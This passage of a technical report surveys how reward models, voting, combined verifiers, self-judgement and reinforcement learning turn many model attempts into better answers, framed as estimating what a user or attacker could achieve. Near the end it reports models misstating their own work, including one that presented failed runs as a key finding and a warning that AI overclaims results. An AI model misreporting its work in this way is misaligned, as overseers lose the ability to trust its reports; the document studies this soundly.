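| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, choosing among 8,192 attempts was worse than making one. The cautious method, which Huang and colleagues call InferenceTimePessimism, accepts an attempt with a probability that rises with its score, instead of always taking the top one, so a single extreme score has less influence. This helped with the two weaker reward models but made no clear difference with the two stronger ones. The figures for the cautious method use its best setting for each case, which a user without an answer key could not identify.

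### Voting among the highest-scoring attempts

Rakhsha and colleagues propose Majority of the Bests, which combines a reward model with a vote. For example, given 128 attempts, a program draws 11 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps the answer from the attempt with the highest reward-model score. It does this 10,000 times and returns the answer it kept most often. It reuses the same attempts and scores each time, so the extra computation is negligible.

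Small draws lose some of the benefit of the reward model. But if each draw is as large as the whole pool, the top-scored attempt appears in at least 63% of draws and wins all of those, so the method returns that attempt. Rakhsha and colleagues found that a draw size equal to the square root of the pool size works well.

Their method beat choosing the highest-scoring attempt in 25 of 30 combinations of model, reward model and benchmark. The results below are from MATH-500 with 128 attempts. A weighted vote adds up the scores of all attempts that give the same answer.

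| Model and reward model | Highest score | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ArmoRM | 51.6% | 60.7% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ArmoRM | 52.2% | 52.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRM | 64.0% | 66.4% | 67.5% | 70.0% |

Across the six combinations on this benchmark, the gain over choosing the answer with the highest reward model score ranged from 2.5 to 11.4 points. The gain was largest where choosing the highest-scoring answer did especially badly, and a simple weighted vote did just as well there. A plain majority vote also beat the highest-scoring answer in five of the six combinations, so someone with a mediocre reward model may do better to ignore its scores and choose the most common answer.

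Majority of the Bests also has a modal ceiling, because if a wrong answer wins most of the draws, the method returns it almost every time. Taking the highest-scoring attempt overall would sometimes find the right answer by luck. Small draws reduce accuracy the most when correct attempts are rare and the reward model is accurate, because most draws then contain no correct attempt. An evaluator studying a task that a model solves once in a hundred attempts should therefore also test selecting the highest-scoring attempt overall. Like a vote, the method works only for tasks with a short final answer.

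### Combining several weak verifiers

A person can combine the scores of many reward models, including language models prompted to act as judges. The simplest way is to average them, but this gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues developed Weaver, which estimates how accurate each verifier is and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. They used up to 33 open models to choose among 100 attempts by Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. On average over four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge, a single attempt was right 68.4% of the time and an oracle reached 91.9%. Weaver reached 87.7%, compared with 72.2% for a majority vote, 72.7% for the highest-rated single reward model and 69.1% for an unweighted average of ten leading reward models.

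Weaver needs correct answers for only about 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate how often attempts are right. It works out the accuracy of each verifier mainly from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose three verifiers err independently, and each is as likely to misjudge a right attempt as a wrong one. Verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of attempts, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. If a1 and a2 are the accuracies of the first two, then

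(2 × a1 - 1) × (2 × a2 - 1) = 2 × 0.74 - 1 = 0.48

The other two pairs give 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.16 and dividing by 0.12 gives 0.64, which is the square of (2 × a1 - 1). If the verifiers are better than chance, a1 is 90%, and the same steps give 80% and 60% for the other two. These estimates don't require anyone to mark the attempts.

The calculation fails if verifiers share mistakes, because it treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) designed *FUSE* to reduce this problem. (It is unrelated to the framework for dangerous capabilities of the same name mentioned earlier.) The method needs no known correct answers. It checks the scores for signs of shared errors and adjusts the cut-off at which each verifier counts as accepting an attempt, so that the verifiers behave more independently. It then estimates each verifier's accuracy and learns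 how to weight the verifiers.

On older benchmarks, *FUSE* did about as well as Weaver. Lee and colleagues then tested both methods on 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with 50 attempts per question from Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They left out questions that the model never answered correctly, so the oracle score was 100%. A single attempt was right 52.1% of the time, while Weaver's choice was right 51.2% of the time and *FUSE*'s 54.3%. The best single verifier, which the researchers picked using the answer key, reached 53.5%.

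| Model and test | Single attempt | Combined verifiers | Oracle | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, four benchmarks (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | 68.4% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA Diamond (*FUSE*) | 28.3% | 42.7% | 95.0% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Humanity's Last Exam (*FUSE*) | 52.1% | 54.3% | 100% | 5% |

The high oracle score in the middle row partly reflects lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. The last row is harder to dismiss because seven verifiers, including some of the strongest available, recovered almost none of the possible gain on questions near the limit of current models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues likewise found that Weaver did poorly on very hard mathematics problems with few correct attempts.

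The 82% may also be optimistic. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver scored 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, but it scored 64.1% when Lee and colleagues ran it on data from the same project. The oracle score was also somewhat lower in their run.

Combining verifiers can still work well on hard problems if their errors differ. On 123 problems adapted from proposals for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a single attempt by an open model was right 53.3% of the time and a majority vote 57.7%. *FUSE* and a plain average of nine verifiers both reached 63.8%. The verifiers were similar in strength and made nearly independent errors, so a more elaborate method had little to improve.

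An attacker could use all of these methods with openly available models. Running dozens of large verifiers takes a lot of compute, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single 400-million-parameter model to imitate Weaver's combined score, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. Someone could publish such a model for others to use, though it would need retesting on any new kind of task.

### Choosing between a vote and a reward model

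For tasks with short answers, an evaluator can start with a majority vote, which needs only the attempts themselves. Its score is a reasonable estimate of what a user with no expertise could reach. For code, plans and designs, or when the right answer is usually in the minority, a reward model is the better candidate. If a suitable reward model exists and the answers are short, the evaluator should also test a weighted vote and Majority of the Bests.

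The choice between majority vote and a reward model should rest on a trial with known answers and tasks that resemble the real ones, since success on mathematics problems is weak evidence that a reward model can rank laboratory protocols. The evaluator runs each selector on the same pools of attempts, at several pool sizes up to the number of attempts the person could make. If the person could not obtain the known answers, the evaluator can use them to grade the selectors but not to choose settings or weights for the person.

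Voting is failing when the oracle score keeps rising but voting accuracy stays flat or falls, as Brown and colleagues saw. The evaluator should then look at the questions the vote gets wrong. If one wrong answer leads by a wide margin, more attempts will not help. If the lead changes from one batch to the next, the margin is small, and a larger pool of attempts may produce a stable winner, though not necessarily the right one. When the right answers aren't known, a person can reword the question and run the vote again. If the winning answer changes, that is a reason to doubt it, but getting the same answer again is only weak evidence that it is right, because the model may make the same mistake each time.

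With a reward model, the clearest warning sign is that the winning score keeps rising with the number of attempts while accuracy on problems with known answers levels off or drops. The evaluator should read the top-ranked wrong attempts for a shared feature, such as unusual length or a confident tone, and can limit the pool to the size at which accuracy peaked. Without known answers, the evaluator can check whether several reward models choose the same attempt. If they often disagree, at least some of them are wrong, but even models that agree may share a mistake.

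## Letting the model judge its own attempts

Anyone who can prompt a model can also ask it to pick its best attempt, a method researchers call self-verification. It requires no test suite, reward model or expertise, and it can be used on programs and plans as well as short answers. How much of the oracle score it recovers depends on whether the model is better at judging answers than at producing them.

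### When judging is easier than producing

The generation-verification gap is the amount by which a model's ability to judge answers exceeds its ability to produce them. (Saad-Falcon and colleagues use the phrase differently, for the distance between the right answers a model generates and those a verifier can pick out, which is close to the verifier gap.)

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, sort these gaps by what the model has to judge. Solutions to computational problems, such as Sudoku puzzles, can be hard to find but quick to check. With facts, the gap is between recalling a name and recognising it in a list. With writing, a model may prefer a stronger model's work to its own without being able to match it.

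Judging an answer is no easier than producing one when the only way to check it is to work it out again, as with a long sum. Judging fails when false information in the model caused the mistake, because the model uses the same information to judge the answer. A model also can't determine whether a new alloy will crack under load just by reading a proposed answer.

Davidson and colleagues studied how the gap arises for facts. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

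The researchers then retrained the models with a new answer to each question. The models stopped giving the old answer but still accepted it as correct, along with the new one. If a pool of attempts contained both answers, the models' judgments could not help anyone choose between them.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on past stock-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. When the internet contained little about an event, the models could neither recall nor recognise the answer. With somewhat more coverage they could recognise it but often not recall it, and with the most coverage they could do both. Self-judgement should therefore help most with facts that a model can recognise but often can't recall.

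Choosing among a model's own attempts is harder than these tests, in which researchers supplied the incorrect options. The wrong answers in a best-of-n pool come from the model itself, so they are ones to which it assigned enough probability to generate them.

Davidson and colleagues also compare a judge's accuracy with what it would get by always giving the same verdict. A judge that falls below this baseline can still help someone who is able to resample. If 90% of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate. A judge that accepts 85% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones is only 85% accurate, but 98% of the answers it accepts are right.

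### Scoring attempts one by one or in pairs

A pointwise judge scores each attempt separately, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two attempts. Pointwise judging needs one call per attempt, but comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for eight attempts and 4,950 for a hundred.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues tried both methods on GSM-Plus, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, made eight attempts at each problem, and another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, judged them. A single attempt was right 49.1% of the time. Figures for fewer than eight attempts are averages over subsets of the eight.

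| Attempts | Pairwise judge | Pointwise judge | Majority vote | Oracle | Problems with a tie for the top pointwise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.2% | 57.0% | 49.6% | 63.6% | 56% |
| 4 | 69.7% | 61.2% | 59.7% | 75.0% | 80% |
| 8 | 75.5% | 62.8% | 66.9% | 83.6% | 93% |

Pairwise judging recovered 77% to 80% of the possible gain at every pool size. Pointwise judging recovered 54% with two attempts but only 40% with eight, where it did worse than a majority vote. Pointwise judging gives each attempt a yes-or-no verdict, which cannot separate two attempts that both look right, and larger pools contain more such attempts.

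Pairwise verdicts can depend on the order of the two attempts. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues swapped the order, the judges gave the same verdict on 70% to 85% of pairs, depending on the task. The researchers therefore counted a win only if an attempt won in both positions, and chose the attempt with the most wins.

A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons than a full round-robin, only seven for eight attempts, but a single wrong verdict can eliminate a correct attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, a knockout solved 74.6% of problems and a full round-robin solved 75.8%.

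Pairwise judging can also make results worse. In CommonGen, a model has to write a sentence containing a given set of words and is graded only on whether they are there. Pairwise judging cut the success rate from 80.5% to 72.7%, while pointwise judging left it almost unchanged at 80.7%. The judge probably favoured sentences that read well, even if a required word was missing.

### How repetition can amplify a small edge

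The main result of Sunkaraneni and colleagues limits the total chance of failure by adding one term for coverage and one for identifiability, the judge's ability to tell a correct attempt from a wrong one:

chance of failure ≤ chance that no attempt is correct + n² × (1 - b)^m × e^(-2rs²)

Here n is the number of attempts, and e is about 2.718. The judge gives each attempt m pointwise verdicts, rejecting a wrong attempt with probability at least b each time. It also compares each pair of attempts r times, where r is odd. In each comparison between a correct attempt and a wrong one, it picks the correct one with probability at least 1/2 + s, where s is its edge over a coin toss.

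In the proof, a wrong attempt survives all m verdicts with probability at most (1 - b)^m. To beat a correct attempt, it must then win most of their r comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of independent trials strays far from its expected value, puts the chance of that at e^(-2rs²) or less. There are fewer than n² pairs of a correct and a wrong attempt, so adding up their chances gives the second term. If every correct attempt beats every wrong one, the attempt with the most wins must be correct.

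The formula assumes that the pointwise verdicts never reject a correct attempt. If each verdict does so with probability g, the limit rises by m × g, so adding more verdicts can eventually raise the limit overall.

For each edge that Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured, the table shows how many comparisons per pair would guarantee a selection error of at most 5% in a pool of eight, without any pointwise verdicts. The last column gives the recovery they measured with far fewer comparisons.

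| Task | Edge | Comparisons per pair for the guarantee | Measured recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, two hardest levels | 0.40 | 23 | 85% |
| GSM-Plus | 0.38 | 25 | 77% |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 0.18 | 111 | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified, judge sees the project's code | 0.09 | 443 | 40% |
| SWE-bench Verified, judge sees only the repairs | 0.04 | 2,237 | 24% |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of comparisons. The formula is cautious, so the true requirement would be lower if its assumptions held.

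Taking the majority of repeated comparisons can make a weak judge reliable if the comparisons are independent and the judge is right more often than wrong on every pair. A judge's measured accuracy is an average over pairs, so it doesn't show whether the second condition holds. Suppose a judge picks the correct attempt in 54% of comparisons. If it has a 54% chance of being right on every pair, the majority of 1,001 comparisons is right on about 99% of pairs. But if it is always right on 54% of pairs and always wrong on the rest, the majority is right on only 54% of pairs, however many times each comparison is repeated.

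The results on SWE-bench Verified look more like the second case. When GPT-5.4 nano compared its own repairs, it solved 75.5% of problems with one vote per pair, 76.2% with three and 75.9% with fifteen. The oracle score was 79.0%, so there was room to improve, but the judge seems to have made the same mistakes each time. An evaluator can easily test for this by plotting the score against the number of votes. If the curve flattens early, a different judge or more information will help more than extra votes.

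### What self-judgement recovered in practice

On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 nano judged its own eight repairs, first by giving each a yes-or-no verdict and then by comparing them in pairs. The comparison prompt told it to guess the cause of the bug from the report, list what each repair changed, check whether those changes addressed the cause, and prefer the smaller repair if both would work. The model never saw the benchmark's hidden test results.

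This raised the score from 67.0% to 76.4%, a recovery of 78.3%. The 67.0% baseline came from a separate run, however. The eight attempts in the pool averaged 68.4%, and using that as the baseline lowers recovery to about 75%. The 76.4% is also the best result from six thresholds for rejecting repairs, but the other five gave 75.8% to 76.2%, so a user who picked a threshold at random would have lost at most 0.6 points.

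Better judging could have improved the result only slightly. Of the 118 problems the system failed to solve, 105 had no correct repair in the pool. For the other 13, the pool contained a correct repair, but the judge did not select it.

The judging was also cheap. Generating eight repairs cost about $0.90 per problem, and comparing each pair once added $0.07. Almost anyone with access to the model could therefore get close to its oracle best-of-8 score on this benchmark. They might do equally well by paying for a stronger model. Claude Opus 4.5 reportedly solved 76.4% of the problems with a single attempt at each, for about $1.05 per problem, although the settings differed.

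Other models and tasks gave mixed results.

| Task and model | Single attempt | With the judge | Oracle | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 85% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 70.2% | 75.2% | 81.0% | 46% |
| miniF2F-hard (formal proofs), Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 19.5% | 25.0% | 32.3% | 43% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% |

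The mathematics result is the most impressive, and a majority vote on the same attempts reached only 58.6%. But the result is weak evidence about self-judgement, because the newer Qwen3-1.7B judged the older model's attempts. The judge wrote about 195,000 tokens per problem, compared with 5,700 for all eight attempts, and may have been solving many of the problems itself. An evaluator could check this by having the judge answer the questions directly.

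The programming model reached 75.2% on LiveCodeBench by judging its own attempts, but running the public tests that come with each problem reached the same score. The result on formal proofs could be due to chance (p = 0.064), and Lean can check those proofs without a judge.

With Gemma's repairs, the judge did worse than always choosing the shortest one, which solved 62.8% of problems. But that rule is unreliable, because with repairs from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the shortest was right only 29.4% of the time, compared with 53.8% for a random choice.

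The effect of information is clearest in the experiment described earlier, where the judge gained access to the project's code and recovery rose from 24% to 40% on the same pool of repairs. Those figures imply that the average attempt solved 63.2% of problems, but the paper elsewhere gives 66.4% for this model's pool. With that baseline, recovery would have risen from 5% to 25%. The judge improved either way, since the attempts did not change, but an evaluator comparing recovery figures should first check which baseline they use.

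### Answers rescued and answers spoiled

A judge that overrules the first attempt may replace a wrong answer with a right one or a right answer with a wrong one. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, counts both. In a slightly simplified form, the net gain is

gain = R × q - C × h

R is the share of tasks on which the first attempt is wrong but another attempt in the pool is right, and q is the fraction of these on which the judge picks a right attempt. C is the share on which the first attempt is right, and h is the fraction of these on which the judge picks a wrong one instead. If the judge gives no usable verdict, the first attempt is the final answer.

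Hu drew five attempts per problem from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on LiveCodeBench and repeated this three times, for 2,888 pools of five. The first attempt was correct in 2,089 pools. In another 339, the first attempt was wrong but a later one was correct.

| How the program was chosen | Rescued | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the same family | 199 | 98 | 3.5 points |
| Smaller model of another family | 175 | 118 | 2.0 points |
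| Tests written by a model | 80 | 2 | 2.7 points |
| Public tests | 235 | 0 | 8.1 points |

The judge from the same family fixed more than half of the failures it could have fixed, but it lost half of that gain by replacing right answers with wrong ones. The model-written tests agreed with the official grader on only 53% of programs, compared with 93% for the public tests. The model-written tests still did almost no harm, because the selector usually kept the first attempt when they gave no clear result.

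The judge breaks even when R × q equals C × h, so the largest share of right answers it can afford to spoil is

break-even h = q × R / C

The same-family judge rescued 58.7% of the rescuable failures, which puts its break-even point at 9.5%. It spoiled 4.7%, so it came out ahead.

The break-even point depends heavily on the pool. The next table assumes a judge that always rescues 60% of rescuable failures.

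| Pool | First attempt right (C) | Rescuable (R) | Break-even h |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8% | 26.2% | 32% |
| LiveCodeBench, Hu's pools | 72.3% | 11.7% | 9.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, Hu's pools (C assumed) | 80% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

A judge that replaces 5% of right answers with wrong ones would improve results on the first three pools and worsen them on the last. The same judge can therefore become harmful as the model improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to lose.

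Hu observed this on GPQA Diamond. All five attempts gave the same answer in 87.5% of pools, and the oracle score was only 3.03 points above the first attempt's. The same-family judge lowered the score by 1.68 points. Choosing at random would have left the score unchanged on average, since the first attempt is itself a random draw, so the judge did worse than chance. But the loss is only about three questions per run of 198 and may partly be bad luck.

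The small gap is specific to this model and these settings. Lee and colleagues measured a gap of more than 60 points for Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, though lucky guesses explain part of it.

Language-model judges also made results worse on Hu's set of hard MATH problems, while a program that recognised equivalent answers written in different notation beat a majority vote by 4.7 points. Sunkaraneni and colleagues report 85% recovery on MATH, but their judge was choosing among attempts by a weak three-billion-parameter model that failed half the time. Hu's attempts came from a much stronger model, which leaves a judge less room to improve the results.

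Before building a judge, an evaluator can measure R on a sample of tasks with known answers. If R is 3%, even a perfect judge adds only three percentage points.

### When models misjudge their own work

Tests that use problems software can grade may overstate how well models judge their own attempts. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended tasks that call for judgement.

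A model working alone may also submit its first attempt without making others to compare it with. Sunkaraneni and colleagues used a program that forced the model to make eight attempts and compare them. Testing a model this way measures what a person could get with the same program, which may be much better than what someone gets by typing a request and accepting the reply.

A model can also miss a fault in its own work when nothing outside the work points to it. In one example from Hong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Asking it to reread the report might not have helped, since the report was consistent with the mistaken set-up.

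In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found that models trying to invent a training method achieved at most 15% of the gain from a recent method invented by humans. They warn that AI will claim to have done better than it did.

Several studies have found that models favour their own outputs, but researchers disagree about why. According to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), some of this preference may reflect real differences in quality, but a bias remains after controlling for quality and extends to other models from the same family. Models may prefer familiar text, or the same stylistic preference may shape both what they write and what they score highly.

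When a model judges a pool made up only of its own attempts, a general bias toward its own work raises all the scores and may hardly change the ranking. The bias does more harm when the pool also contains work by people or other models, or when the judge has to decide whether an attempt is good enough to stop at. If the bias comes from familiarity, it could also distort the ranking of the model's own attempts, because the judge would favour the most typical answer and so fail on the same questions as a majority vote.

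An evaluator can test for this bias by mixing in better attempts from another source, hiding who wrote each one, and counting how often the judge picks the better attempts. A judge from another model family may be less biased, but if it is also weaker, the benefit can disappear. Hu's smaller judge from another family did worse than the same-family judge.

### Where self-judgement recovers most of the gap

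Self-judgement works best when the evidence of success is in the attempt itself and the model can check it piece by piece. In the planning puzzle Blocksworld, the model rearranges stacks of blocks. Finding a plan can take a lot of searching, but checking one only requires following each move. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 59.5% of 598 puzzles on its first attempt. It solved 99.0% when model judges chose among five attempts, and 74.6% when the most common plan was chosen instead.

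A simple program that follows the moves also reached 99.0% on the same attempts, using about a sixth of the model tokens. Someone could often write such a program for the tasks that suit self-judgement, so self-judgement most helps people who lack the skill or time to write one.

Recovery is lower when the evidence needed to judge an attempt lies outside it. Whether a software repair works depends on the rest of the project, which is why access to the code helped. The judge may also lack the knowledge to recognise an error, or may rely on the same mistaken assumption that caused it. In these cases, having the model reread the attempt adds little, and the person needs evidence that the model did not produce, such as a test result, a database record or a measurement.

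The judge also has to apply the standard used to score the task. CommonGen outputs are easy to check, but pairwise judging made results worse because the judge rewarded something other than use of the required words. An evaluator can often fix this by stating the standard in the judge's prompt. If real users would not know how to do that, the evaluator should also measure performance when the judge is simply asked to pick the best attempt.

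To predict how well self-judgement will work on a new kind of task, an evaluator can measure the edge directly. The evaluator collects pairs of the model's own attempts, one correct and one wrong, from tasks with known answers. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and ties count as half. The 95% margin of error on the edge is about 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of pairs. A dozen pairs are enough to detect an edge of 0.40, but detecting an edge of 0.09 takes about 120 pairs, and 0.04 about 600. The pairs should come from many different tasks, since a judge that misreads a task will probably get every pair from it wrong.

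During this test, the judge should have only the information and tools that the user or attacker could give it. A novice can run the same comparisons as an expert, so if self-judgement has been shown to help, the score with it on open-ended tasks better estimates what a novice could reach than a single-attempt score does. An expert can add private test data, measurements or knowledge of how such work usually fails, so the evaluator should measure the expert's score separately.

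## Training a model to succeed on the first attempt

The selectors described so far choose among attempts the model has already made. Someone with a good check can also use it earlier, to train the model on practice tasks until its first attempt is usually right. Users of the trained model then need neither a check nor a pool of attempts.

### How training makes rare successes common

In the simplest method, developers sample many attempts at each practice task, keep those that pass the check, and train the model to produce similar ones. Reinforcement learning (RL) also trains on the failed attempts, making them less likely. When a program does the checking, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

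GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, samples a group of attempts at each task, gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and calculates

advantage = (reward - group average) / group standard deviation

If 2 of 8 attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets -0.58. Training then raises the probability of the successful attempts and lowers the probability of the failed ones, in proportion to these numbers. If only one of the eight passes, its advantage is +2.65, so a rare success gets more weight.

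*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all eight attempts in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts fails all eight in 92% of groups.

Anyone who can download a model's weights and has suitable practice tasks can train it this way. OpenAI did so with its open model gpt-oss to estimate what attackers could achieve, as described in the sections on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons.

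### What happens to pass@k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RL teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before or only makes it more reliable on those it could. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems with the RL algorithm GRPO. They then tested it on those problems and on 821 it had not been trained on, with 256 attempts at each.

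| Training steps | Pass@1, practice problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@1 on new problems nearly tripled, while pass@256 fell by five points. Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps. After that, pass@1 rose another 16 points on the practice problems but only 3 on the new ones.

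Training can be compared with a selector by treating the trained model's pass@1, its success rate with a single attempt, as the selector's score. On the new problems, training recovered 31% of the gap between the untrained model's pass@1 and its pass@256. On MATH-500, an easier set, training raised pass@1 from 34.5% to 76.3% and recovered 68% of the gap.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in larger Qwen models, in Llama-3.1-8B, and in programming and visual problems. The trained model did better with one attempt, but the untrained model matched or overtook it with tens or hundreds. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

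AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some of these successes could be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the untrained model's rarest correct answers. They found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge.

The drop in pass@k is not inevitable. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, and three of them left pass@256 on the new problems level with the untrained model's or slightly above it.

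### Why training can lose solutions

Suppose a model has two strategies, A and B. A solves 70% of problems and B solves the other 30%. The model picks A 60% of the time, whatever the problem, so its pass@1 is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30%, or 54%. With a hundred attempts per problem, it will almost certainly try both strategies on each one and solve them all.

RL rewards A more often because A works on more problems. If the trained model uses A in 99.9% of attempts, pass@1 rises to 70% but pass@100 falls to 73%, because a hundred attempts usually don't include B.

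*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a general version of this. If each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any change that raises pass@1 lowers the chance of success on at least one problem. The proof assumes that the model has a fixed set of strategies and uses them in the same proportions on every problem, so it doesn't cover a model that learns which problems call for B or discovers a new strategy. The theorem therefore explains how pass@k can fall, but not whether RL adds abilities.

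*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports a similar loss in an experiment with 3,000 mathematics prompts. After training with ordinary GRPO, the model stopped solving problems that it had solved only rarely before. It could still solve them if training kept it close to its original behaviour on those problems.

### Training that extends what a model can solve

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest counterexample to Yue and colleagues in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language based on an old factory-building game, so that no model could have seen solutions to its puzzles. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, solved none of 100 test puzzles with 128 attempts at each, which puts its average success rate below about 0.02%.

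Rewarding only complete solutions didn't help at first, because the model produced none. Sun and colleagues therefore first gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model still solved under 1% of puzzles. Its success rate then rose abruptly, and it eventually solved all the test puzzles. The untrained model may have had a tiny chance of success, but no realistic number of attempts would have shown it.

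Other studies found smaller gains at large k:

- *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal descriptions of what programs should do. With up to 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 96.3% of about 300 problems after RL and 85.7% before it. RL gained 33 problems and lost one.
- In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model stayed about ten percentage points ahead of its starting point on programming problems, all the way from one attempt to 1,024.
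- Cai and colleagues gave five models a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of their ability, followed by RL, and repeated this for three rounds. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5.

The last result depends on help from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues had also found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised the whole pass@k curve, so their paper disagrees with Cai and colleagues' paper less than the titles suggest.

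The evidence for agents is weaker. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the model solved 77 before RL and 81 after, gaining five and losing one. On mathematics problems, which it was not trained on, it gained three and lost three. Chance could therefore explain much of the gain on the search questions.

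These studies suggest that ordinary RL mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, and that partial credit, a teacher or a better choice of practice tasks can help it solve new ones. The distinction matters less to a user who can't check answers, because they benefit from a higher pass@1 either way. An attacker who can check answers perfectly and has a large budget might do better with the model from before RL. If the developer has released those weights too, an evaluator should measure pass@k on both versions.

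### Sharpening without an outside check

A model's scores of its own responses can also be used to train it. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) defines sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the responses it scores most highly itself. One method is to sample N responses to each prompt, keep the one with the highest score, and train the model on the responses kept. The trained model then gives a user much of the benefit of best-of-N in one response.

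Their theory uses the simplest possible score, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a whole response. RL with a penalty for straying from the original model then leads to

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives three responses with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. With β = 0.1, the exponent is 11 and the most likely response rises to 92%. If that response is right, the model has become far more reliable. If one of the others is the right one, its probability falls from 30% to 4%. Sharpening can therefore entrench a common mistake, much as a majority vote does.

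In experiments with seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 responses often beat the usual method of choosing the most likely token at each step. Training some of the models on the selected responses also improved their accuracy. But sharpening can't add information that the model lacks. Huang and colleagues prove that training on selected responses works only if the model already assigns enough probability to good responses, though RL that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes avoid this requirement.

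### Training a model to judge its own answers

Developers can also use a check to train the judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, had three small Qwen2.5 models answer mathematics problems and then judge whether their own answers were right. A program compared each verdict with the answer key, and the models were rewarded only for correct ones. Half the answers in each batch were right and half wrong, so a model could not succeed by always giving the same verdict.

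For comparison, they trained the same models to solve the problems in the usual way, also for 1,000 steps. In a third version, they alternated between the two kinds of training. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% |
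| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% |

Training a model only to judge answers made it about as good at solving problems as training it to solve them. It also shortened the reasoning. The largest model used an average of 1,152 tokens per problem instead of 4,458.

Judge training raised the smallest model's accuracy in assessing another model's solutions from 46% to 62%, while solver training left it at 46%. The largest model reached 69.5% with judge training and 68.8% with solver training, so larger models may gain less from separate judge training.

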